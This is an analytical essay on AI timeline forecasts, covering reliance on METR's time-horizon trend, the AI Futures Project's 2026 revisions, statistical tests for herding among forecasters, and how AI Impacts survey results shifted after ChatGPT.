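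There are reasons to doubt how much the METR graph can support. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that all of 2025's progress at the frontier fell between one and four hours, a range for which METR had just 14 tasks. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objects that the line has few points. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after a revision to the data, the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months instead of seven, which means growth of about tenfold a year instead of about threefold.

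### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's research group, publishes its reasons each time it changes its forecasts. These updates show how far a single measurement can shift several people's forecasts at once. The main milestone in the first two updates was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

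| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons for the April revision. They switched to a new version of METR's measure and added METR's results for three new models. They also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Finally, Kokotajlo was so impressed with one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

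By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast comes from the shorter doubling time, and the estimate of the doubling time comes from METR. Reaching three working years from April's longest 80% horizon, 1.5 hours, takes about 12 doublings, which is 66 months at 5.5 months each or 48 months at four months each. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves another six months. The group's own model lets the doublings speed up, so it gives earlier dates than this calculation.

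METR's change of method also contributed, since the new version of its measure showed a faster trend than the old one. Forecasters who use the measure tend to revise their forecasts when METR changes its tasks, even if no AI system has improved.

Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence, but they had other evidence too. Anthropic's coding product had reached $2.5 billion in annual revenue within nine months, and events were running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would bring the Automated Coder in 2028. Some researchers at AI companies kept predicting even earlier dates. The group gave these predictions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected the milestone by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

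By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for alternatives to the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes two weaknesses of the measure: nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up. The update adds two other anchors, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

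The simplest form of the uplift method needs three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

Months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the milestone in May 2028. It moves to about the end of 2028 if the uplift in August was really 1.4, and to the autumn of 2027 if it was 4.

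Each of these values had some support. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. An experiment by METR (2026) found only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considered the result unreliable and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI made them a median of three times faster but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even this smaller gain. Forecasters who switch from the time horizon to uplift avoid the time horizon's weaknesses, but they still get their numbers from several of the same people and organisations.

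All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, because the time horizon method could have given 2035 and the revenue method 2027, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate models. Each method sets only one quantity in the AI Futures Model, the level of capability at which the Automated Coder arrives. All three share the model's assumptions about future computing power and software progress, so a chip shortage would push back all three dates. One person also chose the inputs to all three methods. The August update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland looked at results from the simplified uplift model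 before setting the uplift inputs.

In November the group revised again, after METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

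Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had thought there was an even chance of this before 2029, and the others had expected it later. The group called METR's report the biggest single source of the revision.

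They supported the new date with several methods. One kept only the simulations in the existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Others extended recent trends in AI's skill at choosing experiments, the speed-up that staff reported, or the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, and gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Although the calculations differ, most of them start from data about one company over roughly one year. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, or METR overestimated it, most of the dates would be too early.

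METR reported that its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. At 1.4, with the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

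How far a reader should revise depends heavily on how much they trust the measurement. Suppose a reader starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and thinks METR would report a figure that high half the time if it were true. If METR would also report it 5% of the time when the real speed-up was smaller, the reader's probability should rise to 29%. If that false alarm rate were only 1%, it should rise to 68%. Lifland and colleagues had good reasons to doubt their model's 4%, so they could reasonably revise further. But everyone who revised because of METR's report shared the same risk that it was a false alarm.

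Readers could also find the estimate in several places, but someone who read all of them had still seen only one measurement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on the day METR published the estimate, Lorica and Bot Mutiny wrote about it the next day, and the AI Futures Project's revision followed four days later.

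The AI Futures Project has also influenced work at METR. According to a METR progress report (2026), a researcher there published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that forecasts when AI will almost fully automate AI research. If the two models produce similar dates, that is partly because they use similar equations.

### Different dates from the same trend

Forecasters have good reason to rely so much on METR. If one measurement is better than the others, everyone should use it, and a forecaster who ignored it to be more independent would usually be less accurate. METR's author argues that the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large mistakes about one model's horizon, or about how long people take to do the tasks, barely change the slope. Other data partly support the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities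 Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by models trained to reason step by step.

Forecasters who use the same trend can still reach different dates. In 2025 Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both worked from it, but Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that the doublings would soon become much faster, and Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. Greenblatt also expected a gap of about two years between success on month-long benchmark tasks and the full automation of research engineering. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model, and their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2027 to 2070. The researcher Ege Erdil can see the same trend and expects full automation much later than Lifland does. METR's author notes that changing the one input to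 the AI Futures Model that controls how quickly the doublings speed up can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. These differences mean that forecasters are applying their own judgement, so part of their error may be independent.

They all still share the part that comes from the trend. Suppose three forecasters agree that the time horizon doubles every four months but think that AI needs 8, 10 and 13 more doublings to automate programming. They forecast 32, 40 and 52 months. If the doubling time turns out to be seven months, and they were right about everything else, they should have forecast 56, 70 and 91 months. All three forecasts and their mean are at least two years too early, even though the forecasts spanned 20 months. If they all assume seven months and the truth is four, their forecasts are too late by the same amounts.

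An error in the level of the time horizon would distort forecasts less than an error in its growth rate. If METR overstated every horizon by a factor of two, forecasts that extend the trend would be early by one doubling, or about four to seven months. But some gaps are much larger than a factor of two. METR reports that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a difference of about five to six and a half doublings. A forecaster who applied the software trend to this kind of office work would be about two years early if each doubling took four months.

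The most serious error forecasters could share would be misjudging how well METR's tasks represent real work. METR needs tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies can train their models on tasks of the same kind. The tasks also tend to be self-contained and well defined, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. If AI is improving faster at gradable tasks than at the rest of a researcher's job, the time horizon could keep doubling on schedule while full automation remained further away than the forecasts imply. Each new result would then fit the trend, and forecasters might together become more confident in dates that were too early.

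## How can dependence between forecasters be detected?

Many forecasters of AI rely on the METR time horizon, but we can't infer from this how much of their error they share or whether any of them copy each other. Statisticians have developed several tests for dependence in the forecasts themselves. Most come from economics, where the same people forecast inflation or company earnings year after year and soon learn the outcomes. AI forecasters rarely learn outcomes that quickly, so it matters which tests work without known outcomes.

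### Errors on resolved questions

The most direct method is to correlate two people's errors on questions they have both answered, once the outcomes are known. Suppose Maya and Tom have never met or read each other's work. Both forecast the best score any AI system will reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of the year. Each error is the actual score minus the forecast.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
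|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, no surprise | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Tom, no surprise | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Maya, after a surprise | +10 | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| Tom, after a surprise | +10 | +2 | −2 | +6 |

In the first two rows, the correlation between Maya's and Tom's errors is zero. In the last two, a new training method that neither of them foresaw has added eight points to the scores on benchmarks 1 and 4, and the correlation is 0.8. We can correctly conclude from that figure that averaging their forecasts would help little, but we can't tell why their errors are correlated, because the correlation would have been the same if Tom had copied part of Maya's work.

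If the new method had instead added eight points on all four benchmarks, the correlation would have stayed at zero, because the calculation first subtracts each person's average error. The surprise would have appeared as an eight-point bias in both records. Anyone who measures error correlation should therefore report average errors too.

The method also needs many questions. With 20 resolved questions and a measured correlation of 0.3, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. At 0.66, even an enormous crowd would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent forecasters, while a correlation of zero would impose no such limit. Adding forecasters narrows the interval only to a limited extent, because they all face the same surprises.

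Comparing different pairs of forecasters can hint at why their errors are correlated. If colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.6 and strangers' errors 0.3, the colleagues probably share something that the strangers don't. They might use the same data, talk to each other, or have been hired for a similar outlook.

### Disagreement compared with error

Another approach compares how far forecasters are from one another with how far they are from the truth. Gualdi and De Martino use what they call the herding ratio:

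Herding ratio = average squared error / average squared distance from the group's mean.

One way to detect dependence is to divide forecasters' typical error by the spread of their forecasts. This ratio should be about 1 if the forecasters are independent and unbiased. Earlier research on company earnings found a ratio of about 5, including *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2005), which had about 11 analysts for each US stock.

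In a large group whose errors average zero and have correlation r, the herding ratio is 1/(1−r), so a ratio of 5 would imply a correlation of 0.8. But a shared bias also raises the ratio. If forecasters have independent errors with a variance of 100 and all share a bias of 20 units toward optimism, the average squared error is 500 and the ratio is again 5. The ratio therefore can't separate herding from shared optimism. A single unlucky surprise can also raise it, so one resolved question provides very little evidence.

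Researchers can sometimes detect herding from how much forecasters disagree, without knowing any outcomes. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses a theoretical result that, as more forecasters join, the spread of forecasts shrinks if they gain from being close to one another and grows if they gain from standing out. The study used mergers between brokerage firms, which change the number of analysts, as a natural experiment and found strong evidence that analysts had an incentive to herd. To use this method on AI timelines, researchers would need a similar event that changed the number of forecasters without also changing what they knew.

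### Overshooting the consensus

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that common surprises and shared optimism are much less likely to mislead. It compares each forecast with two numbers: the consensus when the forecaster published and the eventual outcome. The test statistic is

S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high + share of forecasts below the consensus that prove too low).

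If forecasters honestly publish their medians, the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below each forecast, wherever the consensus was, so S should be 0.5. A forecaster who herds toward the consensus from above publishes a number below their true median, which is less likely to be too high than the median itself. The reverse happens below the consensus, so herding pushes S below 0.5. Exaggerating differences from the consensus, which economists call anti-herding, pushes S above 0.5.

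For example, suppose the consensus is a score of 50 on each of 20 benchmarks. Vera forecasts ten of them and privately expects 60 on each. Otto forecasts the other ten and privately expects 40. The scores turn out as follows:

- Vera's benchmarks: 45, 48, 53, 56, 59, 61, 64, 66, 70, 75
- Otto's benchmarks: 25, 30, 34, 36, 39, 41, 44, 47, 52, 55

If both publish what they believe, five of Vera's forecasts are too high and five of Otto's are too low, so S = 0.5. If both move halfway to the consensus, Vera publishes 55 and Otto 45. Then three of Vera's forecasts are too high and three of Otto's are too low, so S = 0.3.

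Now suppose that an unexpected advance raises every score by the same amount.

| Unexpected rise in every score | S if both are honest | S if both herd |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ × (5/10 + 5/10) = 0.5 | ½ × (3/10 + 3/10) = 0.3 |
| 3 points | ½ × (4/10 + 6/10) = 0.5 | ½ × (2/10 + 4/10) = 0.3 |
| 40 points | ½ × (0/10 + 10/10) = 0.5 | ½ × (0/10 + 10/10) = 0.5 |

The three-point rise makes fewer of Vera's forecasts too high and more of Otto's too low, and the two changes cancel. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, cite this cancellation as a reason why common shocks don't distort the test when forecasters are honest. But the 40-point rise puts every score above every forecast, so S is 0.5 whether or not anyone herded. The test therefore couldn't detect herding if AI progress exceeded everyone's forecasts.

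Small samples also make S imprecise. *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) gives the variance of S when nobody herds as approximately (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/16, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of forecasts above and below the consensus. With ten of each, the standard error is 0.11, so even the 0.3 in this example is less than two standard errors from 0.5.

The test also fails on a single question, such as the year of HLMI, however many people answer it. Suppose everyone faces the same consensus of 2045, some forecasts fall on each side of it, and HLMI arrives in 2050. Every forecast earlier than 2045 is also earlier than 2050, so the half of the formula that covers those forecasts equals 1, and S can't be lower than 0.5 even if everybody herded. The test needs many questions, with outcomes both above and below the consensus.

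Bernhardt and colleagues applied their test to professional financial analysts and found anti-herding, meaning that the analysts' earnings forecasts went too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. Pierdzioch and colleagues found the same in more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding was associated with less accurate forecasts.

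Yet Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, concluded that analysts do herd when they recommend stocks. Share prices react more strongly when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer, which suggests that investors think analysts need stronger evidence to depart from the consensus. Both findings could be right, because an analyst might exaggerate an earnings forecast and still hesitate to be the only one recommending that investors sell.

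### Predictable revisions

Revision tests look at how people change their forecasts of one event over time. A forecaster who uses information well has already accounted for everything they know, so what they know shouldn't predict the direction of their next revision. If a rise in their probability tends to be followed by another rise, they are reacting too slowly, and if it tends to be followed by a fall, they are overreacting.

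*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An AI forecaster might therefore overreact to each small benchmark gain and underreact to a real breakthrough. A test that averaged over both errors could miss them because they can offset each other.

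A few revisions in one direction prove little. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. Even if each revision had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a one in four chance that all three went the same way.

To look for herding, researchers ask whether people who were above the consensus tend to come down and people below it tend to go up. They estimate

Next revision = a + b × (own last forecast − consensus).

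A negative b suggests herding. If b is −0.5 and a is zero, a forecaster who was ten points above the consensus lowers their forecast by five points on average.

Clements showed that the revision test can indicate herding among people who pay no attention to one another, because their forecasts contain noise, meaning differences that don't reflect useful information. Suppose Vera's best estimate is 50, the same as the consensus, but she makes a spreadsheet mistake and publishes 56. Next month she corrects the mistake and publishes 50. Her forecast has moved towards the consensus, so the revision test classifies this as herding. But the 56 was more likely than not to prove too high, so the test by Bernhardt and colleagues classifies it as anti-herding.

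Exchange-rate forecasts show this contradiction. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied nine currencies over up to 30 years, most with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters. The revision test suggested herding in nearly 90% of cases, but S was above 0.5, pointing to anti-herding, for about 77% of forecasters. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to varied views and noise.

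The share of cases that suggested herding fell to less than half when Allayioti and Garratt replaced the current consensus with an older one that forecasters would already have seen. Clements explains why this choice matters. Suppose that some people have tried an unreleased AI system and expect more progress than everyone else. Once the company releases it, everyone can try it and the forecasts converge. A researcher who compares the forecasts with the consensus of the same date will see forecasters move toward that consensus, even if none of them knew what it was. In Clements's model, b is then −1 whether or not there is any noise. Clements's analysis of US inflation and growth forecasts from 1981 to 2013 did not support herding.

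### How much should a probability move?

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to test revisions without knowing what news the forecaster saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

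Expected movement = expected reduction in p(1−p).

The proof is short. Suppose a probability moves from p to q. The squared change minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational forecaster can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they would already have changed it. The average of p − q is therefore zero given what they know now, and so is the average of the whole expression. By the time a question resolves, the uncertainty has fallen to zero, so the expected total movement equals p(1−p) for the first forecast.

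In an example from the 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin consider someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

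A single record is rarely enough to show that a forecaster overreacts. A forecaster who swings ten times between 30% and 50%, and ends where they began, has a movement of 0.40 and no reduction in uncertainty, which looks like overreaction. But Augenblick and Rabin proved that, for a question that starts at 50% and resolves, a rational forecaster's movement exceeds 2.69 less than 5% of the time. Reaching that threshold would take 68 swings of 20 percentage points, though their simulations suggest that the true threshold is about half as high. Too little movement is even harder to establish from one record, since a rational person may see only a long series of tiny hints.

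Large collections of forecasts are more informative. Across nearly 300 geopolitical questions and more than 3,000 forecasters, forecasts moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved too much on one question also tended to do so on others.

This test can miss copying entirely, because someone who copies every probability from a rational forecaster will also have a rational-looking record. The same is true of someone who ignores some of the evidence but reacts properly to the rest. Excess movement could come from overreaction, noise or following a crowd whose forecasts are volatile.

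### Why the rule fails for a median year

The test works for "What is the chance of HLMI by 2040?" but not for "In what year do you expect HLMI?" A probability lies between 0 and 1, and we can read from it how uncertain the forecaster is about the event. We can't do this with a year, so moving a forecast by ten years may be a huge change for one person and a small one for another. Augenblick and Rabin showed that a similar rule holds for the mean of a forecaster's distribution, but researchers also need to know the variance to use it.

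Another problem with medians is that a rational forecaster may expect their own to move in a particular direction. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, so their median is 2030. They expect news next month that is equally likely to raise the probability of 2030 to 75% or lower it to 45%. The average probability is still 60%, as it should be. But the median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2060, so on average it will be 2045.

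A small change in a person's probabilities can also produce a large change in their median. If the same person went from 51% to 49% for 2030, the median would jump by 30 years.

The date in the question also has to stay fixed. "HLMI within ten years" means by 2036 if asked in 2026 and by 2037 if asked in 2027, so a forecaster can properly give different answers even if they learned nothing in between. Panels that repeatedly ask for probabilities by the same fixed years therefore give researchers much better data than panels that ask only for a median.

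### Separating bias, information and noise

Noise can look like herding in the tests described so far, so it would help to measure noise separately. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a statistical model, developed by Ville Satopää and colleagues, that separates systematic bias, information relevant to the outcome, and unsystematic noise. The model is for probabilities, but the idea is easier to see with numerical forecasts.

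Suppose benchmark scores have a variance of 100. Ana's information accounts for 40 of that, which leaves 60 she can't foresee. Her forecasts also have noise with a variance of 20 and a bias of three points. Her expected squared error is 60 + 20 + 3² = 89. Ben's forecasts have the same bias and no noise, but his information accounts for only 20 of the variance, so his expected squared error is 80 + 0 + 3² = 89.

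Ana and Ben have the same score, but their errors need different remedies. Averaging many people with Ana's information and independent noise would bring the squared error down to about 69, while averaging many people who know only what Ben knows would leave it at 89.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* applies the model to language models trained to forecast with different rewards. Similar gains in accuracy had different sources. One reward mostly improved how the models used information, while with another, a larger share of the gain came from reducing noise. For some rewards, the estimates depended on the evaluation method.

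Related models attribute disagreement to people knowing different things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) assumes every forecaster is calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) likewise removes bias first and then models what remains. If each person makes the best forecast from what they know, the covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much their information overlaps. Researchers need many questions to estimate this covariance, and they still can't tell whether both people read the same report or one told the other about it.

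### Tests that need no outcomes

Two further methods could, in principle, work on a single question whose answer nobody knows. One comes from the herding model by Jia, Keppo and Satopää, in which herding experts put some weight on being close to the others. In this model, a herding expert gives a wider distribution the further their central estimate is from the public evidence, while an honest expert's variance doesn't depend on that distance. Researchers can therefore look for herding in the relation between central estimates and variances.

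*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* proves that infinitely many combinations of herding and information fit the central estimates alone. When the variances are also known, two combinations still fit the forecasts for a single question. For instance, a group with h = 0.1 and private evidence as precise as the public evidence can produce the same pattern as a group with h = 0.31 and private evidence about 3.4 times as precise. Forecasts of several outcomes can distinguish between the two, provided the information about some outcomes is better than about others.

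The method would probably give misleading results for AI timelines, because it assumes symmetrical distributions and equally informed experts. AI can't arrive in the past, so forecasters who expect it soon have little room for error on the early side, while those with late medians tend to have wide ranges. These differences in their ranges might look like herding even if none of them had seen anyone else's forecast.

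The other method asks people for their own forecast and for their guess at the average of everyone else's. Asa Palley and Jack Soll used such pairs of answers to deal with shared information. Suppose that shared evidence points to 2040, and that everyone weights it equally with their own private evidence. Lena's private evidence points to 2030, so she forecasts 2035. Because she thinks AI will arrive in 2035, her best guess is that other people's private evidence also points to 2035 on average. She therefore expects their average forecast to be 2037.5, halfway between 2035 and 2040. Raj's private evidence points to 2050. By the same reasoning, he forecasts 2045 and expects the others to average 2042.5.

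Lena's and Raj's own forecasts are ten years apart, and their guesses about others' forecasts are five years apart. The ratio of the second gap to the first, 0.5, is the weight they put on private evidence. If they shared no information, each would expect the others to agree with them on average, and the ratio would be 1. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more of the group's information is shared.

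This reasoning requires people to know what evidence the others have. Many people overestimate how much others agree with them, which would make shared information look smaller than it is. AI forecasters could look up the latest survey median and give that as their guess, and the ratio would then be close to zero even if each had good private evidence. If people put half their weight on a famous forecaster's date, the answers would look the same as if they had all studied the same data.

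### What AI timelines lack

The tests that use outcomes have very little data on AI timelines, because most resolved questions concern benchmarks, revenue or computing power over a year or two. Two forecasters might make independent errors about next year's benchmark scores and still share a mistake about how long it will take to automate research.

The resolved questions are also correlated, because the same trend affects many of them. If AI improves faster than people expected, scores in mathematics, programming and science may all beat their forecasts together. Suppose the surprises on 20 such questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, they provide only about as much information as two independent questions. A researcher who treated them as 20 independent questions would be far too sure of the result. The test by Bernhardt and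 colleagues could also have too few outcomes on one side of the consensus if the surprises consistently went in the other direction.

Definitions also differ between forecasters and change over time. One person may use "AGI" for a system that can do most office work, and another for one that can do every job. Their dates for AGI may then differ and look independent even if they agree completely about the future. If a platform rewrites a question, the probabilities before and after refer to different events, so the difference between them isn't a change of mind. Someone testing forecast revisions could also mistake the effect of METR's change of tasks for news about AI or for herding.

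An experiment could avoid some of these problems. The organisers of a panel such as LEAP could show the latest median to a randomly chosen half of its members before they answer, and withhold it from the rest. If the forecasts of those who saw the median were closer to it than the others' forecasts, seeing it must have caused the difference. The organisers could learn this without waiting until 2050 for the forecasts to resolve. They would still not know whether those members had moved too far or had sensibly learned from people who knew more.

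## How did surveyed experts' forecasts change after major AI releases?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, in November 2022 and March 2023. Researchers may have changed their minds after seeing the same impressive systems, but AI Impacts also invited a wider range of researchers in 2023, and some respondents may have picked up earlier dates from colleagues or the press.

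### The AI Impacts surveys

Respondents to AI Impacts' HLMI question give three points on a curve, such as the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Other respondents forecast the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these dates for the first three rounds:

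| Round | When people answered | Respondents | HLMI, 50% year | Full automation of labour, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May and June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | Summer 2022, before ChatGPT | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023, almost 11 months after ChatGPT | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2016 response rate as somewhat higher.

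The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in that period. Respondents thought HLMI was about 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, a drop roughly equal to the time that had passed. The estimate then fell to 24 years in the next 14 months. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI changed much less over those months, from 2029 to 2027.

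AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey, with 1,580 respondents, in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT and about three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. It published the results in September 2026 under a title ending "sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast had not shifted to a much earlier date. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The corresponding date in the 2023 survey was 2050, but the two figures may be different kinds of average, so the four-year difference may not reflect a change in forecasts.

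OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in the same month that AI Impacts published the survey results. The responses were 21 months old in September 2026, so they may not have reflected AI researchers' views at that time. This age difference could fully explain any disagreement between the survey and newer forecasts.

### Why did the HLMI date move by 13 years?

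Question wording can't explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in both rounds. The calculations probably don't explain it either. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging people's curves both require judgement, but the known effects on the HLMI date are small. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after minor corrections to its code and data. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined the 2016 answers differently and got 2058 instead of 2061.

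AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. The 2023 respondents who had published at the original two held opinions very similar to everyone else's, so the wider range of venues explains little of the shift in forecasts.

The other differences in background that AI Impacts reports are too small to explain the change in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The largest was that respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if the sample had gone from having nobody educated in Asia in 2022 to having only such people in 2023, the date would have moved by about 11 years, and the real change in the mix of respondents must have been far smaller. Differences that AI Impacts didn't measure are harder to exclude, since about 85% of the people it reached didn't answer.

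We also can't tell how many individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts presumes that some people had taken an earlier round, but the published comparison is between two whole groups. A minority can move the average curve a long way. Suppose the 2022 curve gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2047. It could rise to 50% because every respondent added ten percentage points, or because one in six became certain of HLMI by 2047 while the rest kept their pre-ChatGPT forecasts.

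Zhang and colleagues followed the same people over time, though before ChatGPT. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Those people's combined HLMI date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, while a new sample of researchers gave 2060. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant, so even a shift slightly larger than the well-known one in 2023 could have been chance in a panel this small.

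### News or copying?

The forecasts for particular tasks suggest that real news contributed to the 2023 shift. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both rounds. The forecast dates became earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and on average they moved one year earlier. Since 14 months had passed, the average expected wait had shortened by a little over two years. For a task forecast in 2022 to be ten years away, that would shorten the wait by about a fifth, compared with more than a third for HLMI.

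This mixed pattern fits better with respondents considering each task separately than with a general belief that everything was speeding up. In an earlier comparison, researchers responded to news even more selectively. Zhang and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2019, the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, which they suggest may have been due to progress in language models. The HLMI date barely changed over those years.

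The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38% in 2023, even though two widely signed open letters had warned about the dangers of AI that year. The median respondent's chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI stayed at 20%, as in 2016 and 2022. If copying had driven the 2023 revision, we might also expect respondents to have adopted other ideas that were in the news. They may have copied only the dates, but they had not simply taken on the public mood.

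Respondents could also look up other researchers' forecasts and copy them before answering, because AI Impacts' invitations link to its earlier surveys. In 2023, this would have drawn answers towards the old date of about 2060 and made the revision smaller. If many respondents did this, their views had shifted by more than 13 years.

Individual forecasts remained far apart in 2023. AI Impacts reports a narrower margin of error around the combined forecast than in 2022, but attributes this to the larger sample, not to respondents converging. It also asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. People can be wrong about how unusual their views are, but few of these respondents seem to have been trying to match a consensus.

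Some researchers may still have copied others. A researcher who had never thought much about HLMI might have heard a respected colleague say "twenty years" in 2023 and repeated it. Answers would still vary widely if researchers listened to different colleagues. The evidence best fits people reacting by different amounts to the same big news, perhaps with some copying that the surveys can't measure.

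### How the question changes the answer

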